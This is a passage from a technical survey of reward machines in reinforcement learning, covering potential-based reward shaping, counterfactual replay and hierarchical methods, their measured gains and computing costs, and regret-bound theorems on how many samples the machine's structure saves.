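For example, staying in u₀ earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 with the negative potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues see an incentive to fetch coffee because an ordinary step earns 0.1 with coffee and only 0.09 without it. But this incentive disappears in the long run. Staying in u₀ forever is worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and fetching coffee on the next step and then staying in u₁ forever is also worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Only delivery increases the total, to 0.9 + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ if it happens on step n.

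Shaping can therefore help only by changing the estimates while the agent is still learning. As the overview notes, when values are stored in a table, shaping is equivalent to adding the potentials to the initial estimates. In the gridworld experiments, all estimates started at 2 to encourage exploration. For the coffee task, the negative potential has the same effect as starting at 1.1 in u₀ and 1 in u₁, much closer to the highest possible true values of 0.9 and 1. This may explain why shaping helped Q-learning and CRM there, since the agent had less overestimation to correct.

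### Why breaking a decoration earns a reward

With the negative potential, the agent earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, because moving from a state with negative potential to one with potential 0 always adds a positive reward, even if the new state is a failure. Breaking decorations is still not a good policy, because doing it immediately from u₀ is worth 0.9 in total, the same as waiting forever and less than any delivery.

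Shaping can still mislead the agent early on. If all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, stepping on a decoration in u₀ raises that action's estimate to 0.45, while the first ordinary step raises its action's estimate to only 0.045. Starting the estimates at 2 avoids the problem, because the target for an ordinary step is then 0.09 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.89, above the 0.9 for stepping on a decoration.

Giving "broken" a lower potential than "delivered" would break the guarantee. The term γ^T · Φ(last state) would then depend on how the episode ended, so it would act as a real penalty and could change the optimal policy.

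The positive potential penalizes failures from the start, and it penalizes every wasted step. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) uses a potential of this kind, γ raised to the power of the machine state's distance from the goal. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extends such potentials to agents that are unsure of the machine state by averaging the potential over the possible states. An agent that is 70% sure it has coffee would have a potential of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97.

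With either sign, the potential gives the agent no direction to walk in, because it is the same in every cell until the machine state changes. The calculation treats the coffee as one step away even if it is across the building. The automated method also works only for simple reward machines, because it has no information about environment states or actions.

Shaping can also interfere with HRM because its options end in machine states with non-zero potentials. If the options' own rewards include the shaped rewards, with the negative potential and r⁺ = 1, the fetching option's return is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ for reaching the coffee on step n and 0.9 for never reaching it. Without shaping, the returns are 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ and 0, so shaping cuts the incentive to reach the coffee to a tenth. This may be part of the reason shaping made HRM worse in the experiments, a result that Toro Icarte and colleagues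 could not explain with certainty.

### What each method reads from the machine

The three methods need different information from the machine. For coffee and mail without decorations, they compare as follows:

| Method | Information from the machine | Updates per environment step | Policy it converges to, with tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | Next state and reward from every machine state | 4 | Optimal |
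| HRM, pruned | The same, plus the edges as subgoals | 5, plus 1 when an option ends | Possibly suboptimal |
| Q-learning with shaping | The value of each machine state, computed in advance | 1 | Optimal |

HRM also stores the most estimates. On the 108-cell office map with four actions, CRM stores 1,728 estimates for this task. HRM stores 2,700, of which 2,160 are for its five options and 540 are for its high-level policy.

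Reward shaping requires the least of the learner. A program can read the machine once, before training, and add the extra rewards to the ones the agent receives. The agent still has to observe the current machine state, but it can be an ordinary learner without access to the machine's transitions.

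## How large are the measured gains?

No single ratio describes how many samples a reward machine saves. In some experiments, a learner that doesn't use the machine's structure also solves the task, and counterfactual replay only speeds up learning, while in others that learner never solves the task. Computing time often rises, in one case by a factor of 38.

### Gridworlds and the water world

Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the experiments that most later work builds on. They compared a structure-blind learner on the product MDP with CRM and HRM, and tried each method with and without automated reward shaping. All the methods used tabular Q-learning in the gridworlds, double DQN (which overestimates values less than DQN) in the water world, and DDPG for the simulated running robot.

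| Environment | Tasks | Runs per method | Best final policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office gridworld | Four together, then one alone | 60 | CRM |
| Minecraft-like gridworld | Ten together, then one alone | 60 (10 maps, 6 runs each) | CRM |
| Water world | Ten together, then one alone | 20 (10 maps, 2 runs each) | CRM |
| Running robot, laps | One | 20 | CRM |
| Running robot, chain of points | One | 20 | HRM |

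The four office tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, patrol A to D, and deliver both coffee and mail, always without breaking a decoration. The agent switched to the next task after every episode. CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. HRM improved faster at first but settled on worse policies, and the structure-blind learner was far behind CRM. When the agent learned only the coffee-and-mail task, CRM still did best, but its lead over the structure-blind learner was smaller.

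The lead is larger with several tasks because CRM and HRM can use a step from one task to learn about the others. The structure-blind learner learns only about its current task, so it spends only a quarter of its episodes learning each office task. The smallest machines for the four tasks have a total of 12 non-terminal states, and CRM updates its estimates for all 12 after every step. Single-task runs exclude this sharing between tasks, so they better measure what one machine contributes. The 2018 paper had only multitask experiments, which, according to Toro Icarte and colleagues, led some readers to think that QRM worked only in that setting.

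In the Minecraft-like gridworld, the agent gathers raw materials and makes things from them. To get a gem, it has to collect wood and iron, use a workbench and a toolshed, and then use the axe it has made. The original tasks fixed the order of all the steps, but Toro Icarte and colleagues removed the unnecessary constraints, so the agent could collect the iron at any time before using the toolshed. The structure-blind learner fell much further behind here than in the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless in this environment because the tasks are more complex and the rewards rarer.

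CRM also learned the best policies in the water world, both for ten tasks together and for touching a red, a green and a blue ball in strict order. HRM again led early in the multitask runs. The water world scores are relative to the best run of any method, so they don't show how close CRM came to an optimal policy. In the office, a score of 1 means the policy is optimal, because Toro Icarte and colleagues could compute the best policy in advance.

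The CRM experiments are reported as learning curves, not as counts of the steps each method needed to reach a fixed score. Any claim that CRM needs, say, a fifth as many steps as a learner that ignores the reward's structure would depend on the score chosen. If that learner never reaches the score, the ratio can't be calculated.

### The running robot

The largest measured difference comes from the task of running back and forth between two points. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps per episode and HRM about six, because HRM ran past the turning points at full speed. Toro Icarte and colleagues also trained the learner that does not use the reward machine's structure. After 30 million steps, which took more than three days, its policy was still no better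 than random.

The other task, passing a chain of points to reach F, was designed to suit HRM and to be hard for CRM. HRM learned to reach F in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps, but only in some runs.

The results also depend on the underlying learning algorithm. *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains* (Sun and Lespérance, 2023) tested CRM on six new tasks in two environments. In one task, the running robot had to visit A, B, C, B and C in that order before finishing at D. CRM generally learned fastest and earned the most reward with soft actor-critic, which explores by keeping its actions as random as it can while still earning reward. With DDPG, CRM was slower and earned less but was more stable. HRM generally did worse than either combination. CRM performed very poorly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), as might be expected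 of an on-policy method.

### How the metric affects HRM's score

HRM's final policies can look nearly optimal or very poor, depending on the metric. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of 1 at the end, which an optimal policy finishes in 100 steps and HRM finishes in 104. HRM achieves 100/104 (0.96) of the optimal average reward per step, but γ⁴ of the optimal discounted return, which is 0.66 for γ = 0.9 and 0.41 for γ = 0.8.

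The 2018 paper used discounted return, and the later experiments used average reward per step. The discounted score depends only on the number of extra steps, while the average depends on their share of the trip. In the earlier example with two coffee stations, HRM takes 12 steps instead of 8. Its discounted score is again 0.66, but its average reward per step is now only 0.67 of the optimum.

Either metric can be justified. The agents learn to maximise discounted return, so it measures how well they meet their training objective. But with γ = 0.9, a reward on the hundredth step adds only about 0.00003 to the return, and a score of 0.66 compares two tiny numbers. Average reward per step gives a better idea of how much longer the task takes.

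### The cost in computing time

Toro Icarte and colleagues also measured how long each method took to run:

| Experiment | Structure-blind learner | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
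| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Running robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Running robot, chain of points | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

In the gridworlds, CRM multiplies running time by roughly the number of machine states. On four office tasks with 12 machine states, it took 11 times as long as the structure-blind learner. On the ten Minecraft-like tasks, whose smallest machines have 42 non-terminal states, it took 38 times as long. HRM took 48 times as long because it makes an update for each edge.

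The increase in running time is smaller with neural networks because a graphics processor handles many experiences in parallel. The ten water-world tasks need at least 77 non-terminal machine states, but CRM took only 7.5 times as long as the structure-blind learner. CRM took 10% longer on a single water-world task with three machine states, and less time on the robot's lap task.

Suppose CRM takes 38 times as long per step in a simulator but needs only a fifth as many steps. It then takes about 7.6 times as long in total. On a physical system, each step adds a delay. If the structure-blind learner's step takes time b in the simulator and the physical system adds a delay d, CRM finishes first when

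38b + d < 5 · (b + d),

which means that d must be more than 8.25 times b. A physical robot easily meets this condition, because a table update takes far less than a millisecond.

### Random delays, physical laws and several objectives

Later studies have found similar gains with extended reward machines. In *Continuous-Time Reward Machines* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2025), the time between steps varies at random. The machine specifies the average delay for each action as well as the reward, and both can depend on the machine's state. For example, an ambulance may cross a junction faster once it is carrying medical supplies.

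This affects replay, because a delay observed in one machine state is not a valid sample for another. The algorithm therefore uses the expected delay for each copy's own machine state. If the agent doesn't know the expected delays, it estimates them by averaging observed ones.

Falah and colleagues compared both versions with tabular Q-learning on the product MDP, which doesn't use the machine's structure. They used four small tasks and ten runs per method. The counterfactual methods did better overall on all four tasks. In a delivery task with 121 grid cells and three machine states, the Q-learning baseline did poorly even with reward shaping. The version that estimated the delays performed about as well as the one that knew them, which suggests that most of the gain came from the counterfactual copies and little from knowing the delays.

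*Physics-Informed Reward Machines* (Ajeleye, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) adds physical quantities to the machine state. In its version of the office, the agent must deliver coffee before it gets cold, and the machine tracks the temperature with a differential equation. A continuous temperature would allow infinitely many counterfactual copies, so the method divides it into discrete values and replays a random sample of the resulting machine states. Replay also sped up learning in the paper's other environments, which included water tanks, heated rooms and a road network.

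They report that their agent reached the maximum reward in under 5,000 steps, compared with about 20,000 for the fastest method in Toro Icarte and colleagues' office experiments. However, the task and the movement rules were different. In the new office, for instance, the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. The comparison therefore does not show that the physics made learning four times faster.

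Ajeleye and colleagues also found much longer computing times than the robot experiments would suggest. In the office, replay raised the time per run from 2.6 to 14 seconds. In two experiments with DDPG, replay raised it from 2.2 to 53 minutes and from 0.3 to 69 minutes.

A third extension handles several objectives at once. Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine one machine per objective into a single machine that outputs a list of rewards. The learner looks for the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without making another worse. The researchers tested Pareto Q-learning, a tabular method for this problem, with and without CRM, and averaged the results over 30 runs of 50,000 steps each.

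The environment was a 5 × 5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewarded pressing them in the order A, B, B, and the other rewarded B, A, A. In the simplest task, completing either sequence ended the episode, which left two optimal trade-offs. Learners with CRM found both by the first evaluation, after 1,000 steps, while those without it needed a few evaluations.

CRM made the most difference when the agent could earn the reward for the first sequence only once but the reward for the second repeatedly. The best policies differ in how many times they complete the second sequence before turning to the first. CRM let the learner find all of these trade-offs. Without it, the learner found only a couple, because it soon learned to complete the first sequence early and its value estimates for the alternatives always lagged behind.

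When both sequences were repeatable, CRM again found the whole front, but it ended with a lower hypervolume than the learner without CRM. Hypervolume is a common metric that measures the region of possible outcomes that the learned policies match or beat. CRM still had the higher average score across 50 weightings of the objectives. Aronis and colleagues attribute its lower hypervolume to their 200-step limit on episodes, which cut off policies that CRM had learned for an endless task. Depending on the task, CRM took 1.6 to 4.6 times as long to run.

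### When reward shaping helps

The results for reward shaping are much less consistent than those for CRM. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping improved Q-learning and CRM, but not HRM, in both gridworlds. In the multitask water world, shaping made every method worse, and they conclude that it does not help in continuous environments.

One possible reason is the reward that the shaping method gives for failure. The gridworld learners' high initial estimates offset this reward, but a neural network's initial estimates near 0 do not. However, only two of the ten water-world tasks end in failure when the agent touches a wrong ball, so this can't be the whole explanation.

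In one of Falah and colleagues' tasks, a fire engine and a car take turns to move through traffic. Every method did poorly on this task without shaping, and the counterfactual methods did best with it. When the two vehicles moved at the same time, shaping made little difference. In a treasure hunt, shaping greatly improved the learner that ignores the reward machine's structure, but the counterfactual methods did well with or without it.

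Falah and colleagues suggest that shaping helps less when the machine is small. Their results fit this poorly, because the machine for the turn-taking task had only four states. They also used potentials with the opposite sign from those of Toro Icarte and colleagues, so their results are only weak evidence about the version that failed in the water world.

Two other experiments show that shaping can also hurt in gridworlds. When Ajeleye and colleagues averaged the rewards of two machines and shaped each one separately, the agent received conflicting signals and learned a worse policy. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on learning under safety constraints, tested automated shaping in a gridworld with two algorithms. One became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy, while the other collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. These learners did not reach the best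 policy, even though shaping may preserve it in theory.

### A method that outperformed a reward-machine baseline

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) reports better results than a reward-machine method in the office environment and in DoorKey, a gridworld where the agent needs a key of the right colour to open a door. Its method gives DQN logical rules from easier versions of the task. For example, an agent without coffee should go to the coffee, and an agent with coffee should go to the office. The rules make the recommended actions more likely during exploration and raise their Q-values, but this influence shrinks as training continues.

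They tested this on delivering both coffee and mail, with rules that covered only coffee, and on visiting A, B and C, with rules that covered only A and B. Over five runs, their agent earned the highest average return in both tasks, while the reward-machine agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. In DoorKey, all the methods did about equally well on an 8 × 8 grid with one key, but their method was clearly better with two or four keys. The rules added at most about 5% to the running time.

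These results are weak evidence against CRM. Veronese and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for their baseline but describe it as a form of reward augmentation, in which the agent gets extra rewards for machine transitions. They mention neither counterfactual replay nor a separate value function for each machine state, which the 2018 paper used to speed up learning. Their agent also had more information than the baseline. The office rules use the positions of the coffee and the office, so they can specify which way to walk. A reward machine specifies only that the agent should fetch coffee, and the agent has to learn where the coffee is.

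*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to PPO and reports better results than reward-machine baselines in the office, the water world and DoorKey. The version that uses the rules to choose actions learned fastest in the water world and DoorKey. The version that adds the rules to the training objective collected the most reward in the office but learned slowly at first. To show that such rules help more than the reward machine's structure, an experiment would have to compare them with CRM on an off-policy learner and give both agents the same map information.

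### Learners that see only the history

In the main experiments of Toro Icarte, Falah, Ajeleye, Aronis and their colleagues, the baseline learner runs on the product MDP, so it already observes the machine state. None of these experiments includes a learner that receives the raw history instead. They therefore measure how much an agent gains from using the machine's rules when it already has the machine state, but not how many samples it saves by having that state.

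A few other experiments test learners that must build their own memory. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, a recurrent neural network failed in the water-world test. That test covers only one task and one kind of network, so it gives no general estimate of how many samples a reward machine saves.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests five networks with memory but does not compare them with CRM. In one environment, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid and returns to the start whenever it steps off. After 20 million steps with a reward only for success, the five networks completed the path in 14% to 20% of attempts, compared with 6% for a network without memory.

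Adding a reward for progress along the path raised the success rate of the RetNet network from 16% to 75%. An equally frequent reward for returning to known cells lowered it to 7%, so frequent rewards helped only when they taught the agent what to remember. However, the agent needs memory here because the path is hidden, not because the reward depends on past events, so these figures do not show how many samples a machine state would save in the office.

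## What do the theorems say about the samples saved?

The proved savings are for model-based algorithms, which estimate the environment's transition probabilities and plan with the estimates. Guarantees for algorithms that use the reward machine's structure typically require about |U| times fewer samples than the best guarantees for learners that ignore it, and sometimes fewer still. However, these factors compare upper bounds on the learners' losses, and the actual losses may be far lower. The theorems do not cover CRM.

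### From regret to samples

Regret is the total reward a learner loses during learning compared with always following an optimal policy. In a task with episodes of H steps, each episode adds the difference between the optimal expected return and the expected return of the learner's current policy. In a task that never ends, the regret after T steps is T times the best possible average reward per step, minus the total reward the learner has collected.

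A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. The theorems give upper limits that grow roughly as C√T, where C depends on the size of the problem. The average loss per step is then at most C/√T, which falls to a target ε once

T ≥ C²/ε².

With C = 50 and a target of 0.1, this takes 250,000 steps. Halving C cuts it to 62,500. Reducing regret by some factor therefore reduces the number of steps by the square of that factor. For the task with three errands, which has 26 machine states, reducing regret by a factor of √|U| ≈ 5.1 means 26 times fewer steps.

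### Pooling visits across machine states

Lin and Zhang prove such a limit for episodic tasks. They allow probabilistic reward machines, which Dohmen, Topper and colleagues introduced in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. In these machines, a label σ leads from u to u′ with probability τ(u′ | u, σ). An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every such probability is 0 or 1. In Lin and Zhang's example, a warehouse robot collects an item and delivers it, but the item has a 20% chance of not being ready and the delivery point has a 10% chance of being busy. The learner knows τ and the rewards and observes the machine state, but it has to learn p.

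Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, adapts an existing method called UCBVI. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It counts how often action a in environment state s has led to each s′, and turns the counts into an estimate p̂(s′ | s, a).
2. It combines p̂ with τ to get an estimated product MDP.
3. It works backwards from the last step of the episode to compute the value of every action in every pair (s, u). It adds a bonus to each value, which shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action. Untried actions get the highest possible value, H.
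4. It follows the policy that now looks best.

The bonuses make the agent try actions it knows little about. They have to be large enough to cover the error in p̂, and the main savings come from how the algorithm measures this error. If V is the value of the next pair, the error in the estimate for action a in (s, u) is

Σ [ p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ] · τ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′)) · V(s′, u′),

where the sum runs over all next pairs (s′, u′). Only the first factor is uncertain, and it doesn't contain u′. Lin and Zhang therefore sum over u′ first, which gives

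W(u, s, a, s′) = Σ τ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′)) · V(s′, u′).

W(u, s, a, s′) is the expected value of arriving in s′ when the machine was in u. The error is now Σ [ p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ] · W(u, s, a, s′), a sum over environment states only. Every visit to s helps reduce it, whatever the machine state at the time.

Suppose a move succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent has tried it 2,600 times, spread evenly over 26 machine states. A learner that ignores the reward machine's structure estimates the success rate separately for each state, using 100 tries each, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. UCBVI-PRM makes one estimate from all 2,600 tries, with a standard error of about 0.008, smaller by a factor of √26. CRM also relies on the success rate being the same in every machine state, but it updates values directly instead of estimating transition probabilities.

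Lin and Zhang prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the regret of UCBVI-PRM is at most

72ι√(H|S||A|T) + 2500ι²H²|S|²|A|^(3/2) + 4H√(ιT), where ι = ln(6|U||S||A|T/ρ).

The number of machine states appears only inside the logarithm ι. In the office gridworld, with a million steps and ρ = 0.05, going from 2 machine states to 26 raises ι by only about 10%. For generic methods on the product MDP, the corresponding leading term is on the order of √(H|U||S||A|T).

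Apart from constants and logarithms, the first term dominates when T ≥ H³|S|³|A|² and |S||A| ≥ H. The office has 108 cells and four actions, so episodes of 100 steps meet the second condition, but the first condition requires about 20 trillion steps. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no learner's regret can exceed T. With the constants included and 26 machine states, the second term alone is larger than T until T reaches about 6 quadrillion. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows in extremely long runs, but it guarantees nothing about runs as short as those in the office experiments.

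For such long runs, the leading term is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A one-state reward machine can express an ordinary reward, so the known lower bound for ordinary episodic MDPs, of order √(H|S||A|T), also applies to reward machines.

### Tasks that never end

The first regret bounds for reward machines were for tasks without episodes, such as patrolling a building forever. *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the learner knows the machine and can get from any pair (s, u) to any other. Its bounds depend on the diameter D of the product MDP, which is the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two pairs that are hardest to connect.

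The UCRL-RM algorithm extends UCRL2, which does not use the reward machine's structure. For every environment state and action, UCRL-RM keeps a confidence set of the transition probabilities that are still plausible given the data. It then finds the most favourable model within these sets and follows that model's best policy until the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled.

In UCRL-RM-L1, the confidence set after n visits has a radius of roughly √((|S| + ln T)/n). When UCRL2 runs on the product MDP, its sets are wider because it counts visits separately for each machine state, which makes n about |U| times smaller, and because it allows for |S||U| possible next pairs instead of |S| next states. Together these increase regret by a factor of about |U| when ln T is small compared with |S|. In extremely long runs, ln T is much larger than |S||U|, and the factor falls to √|U|.

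For the office, the smaller factor is irrelevant to this comparison. After a million steps, ln T is about 14, compared with 108 cells, and no agent will take enough steps for ln T to reach |S||U| = 2,808.

But part of the larger factor comes from a weakness of UCRL2, whose confidence sets don't account for the fact that an action usually has only a few possible outcomes. The other version, UCRL-RM-B, has tighter sets that do. Its guaranteed regret is lower by a factor of √|U| than that of UCRL2-B, a structure-blind learner with similar sets. This factor, the same as in the episodic case, is a fairer measure of what the machine's structure contributes.

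### The RM-restricted diameter

Some machines allow a further improvement, because an error in p̂ has little effect if all the possible next pairs have similar values. Two pairs that are d steps apart can differ in value by at most d, since an agent at the worse one could move to the better one, losing at most 1 per step. After one step from (s, u), the machine can be in only a few states, and these may be close together even if the product MDP is large.

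Bourel and colleagues therefore define the RM-restricted diameter of (s, u). They take the machine states that can follow u in one step from s, pair each of them with every environment state, and find the longest travel time between any two of these pairs. The result is at most D.

In their example, the environment has two states, s₀ and s₁. Whatever the agent does, the next state is s₁ with a fixed probability, here 0.1, and s₀ otherwise. The machine's states form a ring. In s₁, one action moves the machine one state clockwise and the other moves it one state anticlockwise. In s₀, the machine's state doesn't change.

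The agent can turn the machine once every ten steps on average. With 20 machine states, reaching the opposite side of the ring takes ten turns, so D is about 101 steps. But from s₁ the machine can move only to the two neighbouring states, which are two turns apart, so the restricted diameter at s₁ is about 21. At s₀ it is about 10. With 100 machine states, D rises to about 501 and the restricted diameters stay the same.

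If the restricted diameters are of order D/|U| everywhere, the main term of the regret bound shrinks by another factor of |U|. For a machine with four states, the improvements in the guarantees are then as follows, leaving out constants:

| Comparison | Regret, any machine | Samples, any machine | Regret, best case | Samples, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-RM-L1 and UCRL2, moderate T | 4 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
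| UCRL-RM-L1 and UCRL2, extremely long T | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| UCRL-RM-B and UCRL2-B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |

In general, the factors in regret range from √|U| to |U|².

The best case is harder to reach than the ring example suggests. The bound for UCRL-RM-L1 is of order

√(c|A|T(|S| + ln T)) + D√(T ln T),

where c is the sum, over environment states s, of the square of the largest restricted diameter at s. The second term still contains the full diameter D. In the ring example it dominates once the ring is large, because the environment has only two states. With 100 machine states, a million steps, a confidence parameter of 0.05 and all constants set to 1, the bound for UCRL2 is about 86 times the bound for UCRL-RM-L1. That is close to |U| = 100 and nowhere near |U|² = 10,000. To get the full improvement, the environment must be large compared with the machine.

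The larger savings also require a machine that can return quickly to an earlier state. Consider a patrol of corners A, B, C and D in a fixed order, where any action taken in the right corner advances the machine. If the agent is at A while the machine is waiting for A, any action advances the machine, and the agent must complete a whole circuit of the building to get back to the same machine state. The restricted diameter is therefore almost as large as the diameter D, so such patrols save samples only by the smaller factors.

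### When the machine's probabilities are unknown

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* extends these results to probabilistic machines whose transition probabilities the learner has to estimate. The learner still observes the labels and the machine state. The paper's algorithm, UCRL-PRM, keeps separate confidence sets for the environment, based on visits to each (s, a), and for the machine, based on how often each label has occurred in each machine state.

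Planning with both collections at once is difficult because the product MDP multiplies one unknown probability by another. Finding the most favourable combination exactly is NP-hard in general. UCRL-PRM therefore plans over a slightly larger set of models, which includes every plausible combination but is easier to search. In the L1 version, this set relies on the fact that the total error in the product probabilities is at most the error in p̂ plus the error in the estimate of τ.

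For moderate T, the regret bound is of order

D√((|S|²|A| + |U|²E)T),

where E is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. UCRL2's bound is of order D|S||U|√(|A|T). The sizes of the environment and the machine are now added instead of multiplied. For an office task with 26 machine states that starts again after each completion, with E = 8, the new bound is about 25 times lower than UCRL2's. With a known deterministic machine, the factor would be about 26. Learning the machine's probabilities adds little to the bound because the machine is so much smaller than the environment.

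However, the bounds for probabilistic machines contain D instead of the restricted diameter, so they do not include the extra improvement for machines like the ring.

### The number of machine states is still there

A bound can grow with |U| even if |U| does not appear in its formula. Bourel and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, even one that knows the machine and the rewards, there is a problem with the given sizes and diameter on which its regret is at least of order √(D|S||A|T).

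The proof uses a task with one important decision. The agent walks down a tree of environment states to one of its leaves and picks an action there, so the number of options is proportional to |S||A|. Each option leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, except for one that leads to the good state slightly more often. The agent stays in the final state for a while and then returns to the top of the tree.

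The machine has two loops of about the same length that share a starting state. From there, reaching the good final state sends the machine round the loop that gives rewards, and reaching the bad one sends it round the loop that gives none. The agent's choices then don't matter until the machine returns to its starting state.

The agent therefore makes about T/D decisions that matter, each with a reward of order D at stake. Choosing n times among k options, one of which is slightly better, is a bandit problem, in which any learner's worst-case regret is at least of order √(kn) for stakes of 1. Here that gives

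D · √(|S||A| · T/D) = √(D|S||A|T).

D depends on the machine's size. In this construction, it is 1.5 times |U| times the diameter of the environment alone. If the environment has a diameter of 20, a machine with 4 states gives D = 120 and one with 16 states gives D = 480. This increase doubles the lower limit on regret and quadruples the corresponding number of samples. An agent that uses the machine's structure doesn't have to relearn the environment for every machine state, but a task with more stages can still take longer to learn because the agent takes longer to get through it.

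The same applies to episodic tasks, where H replaces D. The designer chooses H, but an episode has to be long enough to complete the task, so tasks with more stages usually need a larger H.

The upper limit for UCRL-RM is also higher than the lower limit by a factor of at least √D, even when the restricted diameters are as large as D. With D = 100, that is a factor of 10 in regret, or 100 in samples. Bourel and colleagues leave open whether a better lower limit would depend on |U| directly. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* adds that the lower limit is probably too low for probabilistic machines, because its construction uses a deterministic one.

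### Must a structure-blind learner pay the full factor?

Lin and Zhang write that an off-the-shelf algorithm on the product MDP cannot have a regret bound better than order √(H|U||S||A|T). They cite a general lower bound for MDPs and apply it to an MDP with |S||U| states. The bound shows that some MDP of that size is hard to learn, but that MDP need not come from a reward machine.

Bourel and colleagues point out that no reward-machine problem has one of the classic hard examples as its product MDP, so they needed a new construction for their own lower bound. In the classic examples, one action in one state is slightly better than the rest, and the learner has to search every state for it. In a product MDP, the transition probabilities p are the same for every machine state, so an action with better odds in (s, u) has the same better odds in (s, u′). The learner therefore has only |S||A|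 possibilities to search, not |S||U||A|.

The general lower limit therefore doesn't prove that a learner that ignores the structure must do worse by a factor of √|U| on reward-machine problems. The best known guarantees for such learners are worse by that factor, but a better analysis might tighten them.

A simple case suggests that the cost is real for at least some learners. Suppose an agent keeps pulling one of ten levers, one of which wins slightly more often than the others. The machine moves to the next of its |U| states after every pull, and the prize for winning differs from state to state, between ½ and 1. A learner that keeps separate records for each machine state faces |U| separate bandit problems with T/|U| pulls each. Its worst-case regret is at least of order

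|U| · √(10T/|U|) = √(10|U|T),

compared with √(10T) for a good learner that pools its records. This argument covers only learners that never share data between machine states. It does not rule out an algorithm that receives the pairs without the machine's rules and discovers for itself that many of them behave alike.

Bourel and colleagues also tested UCRL-RM on three patrol tasks, and both versions had much lower regret than UCRL2, UCRL2-B and a third structure-blind method on all three. The first task used a six-state version of RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which the agent swims along a row of states, easily with the current and with difficulty against it. The agent had to visit the two ends in turn. In the other tasks, it had to patrol three corners of a two-room gridworld and four corners of a four-room one. They averaged the results over 100 or 200 runs of 100,000 to a million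 steps.

All the baselines knew the reward function, and Bourel and colleagues gave UCRL2 and UCRL2-B the same improved type of confidence set as their own algorithms. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the value of pooling data about the environment. UCRL-RM-L1 did better than UCRL-RM-B in the gridworlds, but this may be partly because the researchers cut UCRL-RM-B's planning short to save computing time.

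Lin and Zhang compared UCBVI-PRM with UCBVI on warehouses of 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 cells, with episodes of 9, 12 and 15 steps. Over 16 runs, UCBVI-PRM had lower regret in every warehouse, and the gap grew with map size and episode length. They tuned the size of the exploration bonuses for every algorithm, so the experiments don't test the bonuses used in the theorem, which would probably have been far too large for such short runs.

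Both sets of experiments support the claim that pooling helps. But neither enlarges the machine while keeping the map the same, so they can't show whether the saving grows as √|U|, as |U| or in some other way.

### Q-learning and neural networks

Unlike the algorithms in most reward-machine experiments, UCBVI-PRM and UCRL-RM store a model of the environment and repeatedly plan over the whole product MDP. For the office with 26 machine states and episodes of 100 steps, one round of UCBVI-PRM's planning covers 11,232 combinations of cell, machine state and action at each step, with up to 108 next cells for each combination. That is up to 121 million terms per round, although Lin and Zhang reduce the total work by replanning less often.

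Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges, but they don't give a rate. Corazza and colleagues show that counterfactual updates preserve convergence, but not that they speed it up. These theorems therefore don't limit how many steps an agent may need to find a good policy. They also don't show that the rate depends on |S||A| instead of |S||U||A|, though that would be natural.

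The closest result for Q-learning is a recent one by Saha and colleagues, who prove the first convergence rates for average-reward Q-learning with options and apply them to hierarchical learning with reward machines. After k iterations, the mean squared error of the estimated values is at most proportional to 1/k, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many iterations.

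Each iteration updates every state–option combination at once, using new samples for each. An agent in a real building can't do this, because it is in only one cell at a time. Counterfactual copies would supply samples for the other machine states but not for the other cells. The bound also contains the fourth power of a look-ahead length J, which can be as large as the number of state–option combinations. The bound therefore gives a rate of convergence but doesn't show that the machine's structure reduces the number of samples.

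All these guarantees are for finite tables, so none of them applies to the neural-network versions of CRM and HRM.

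## Does the gain come from the shorter description or from letting the learner read it?

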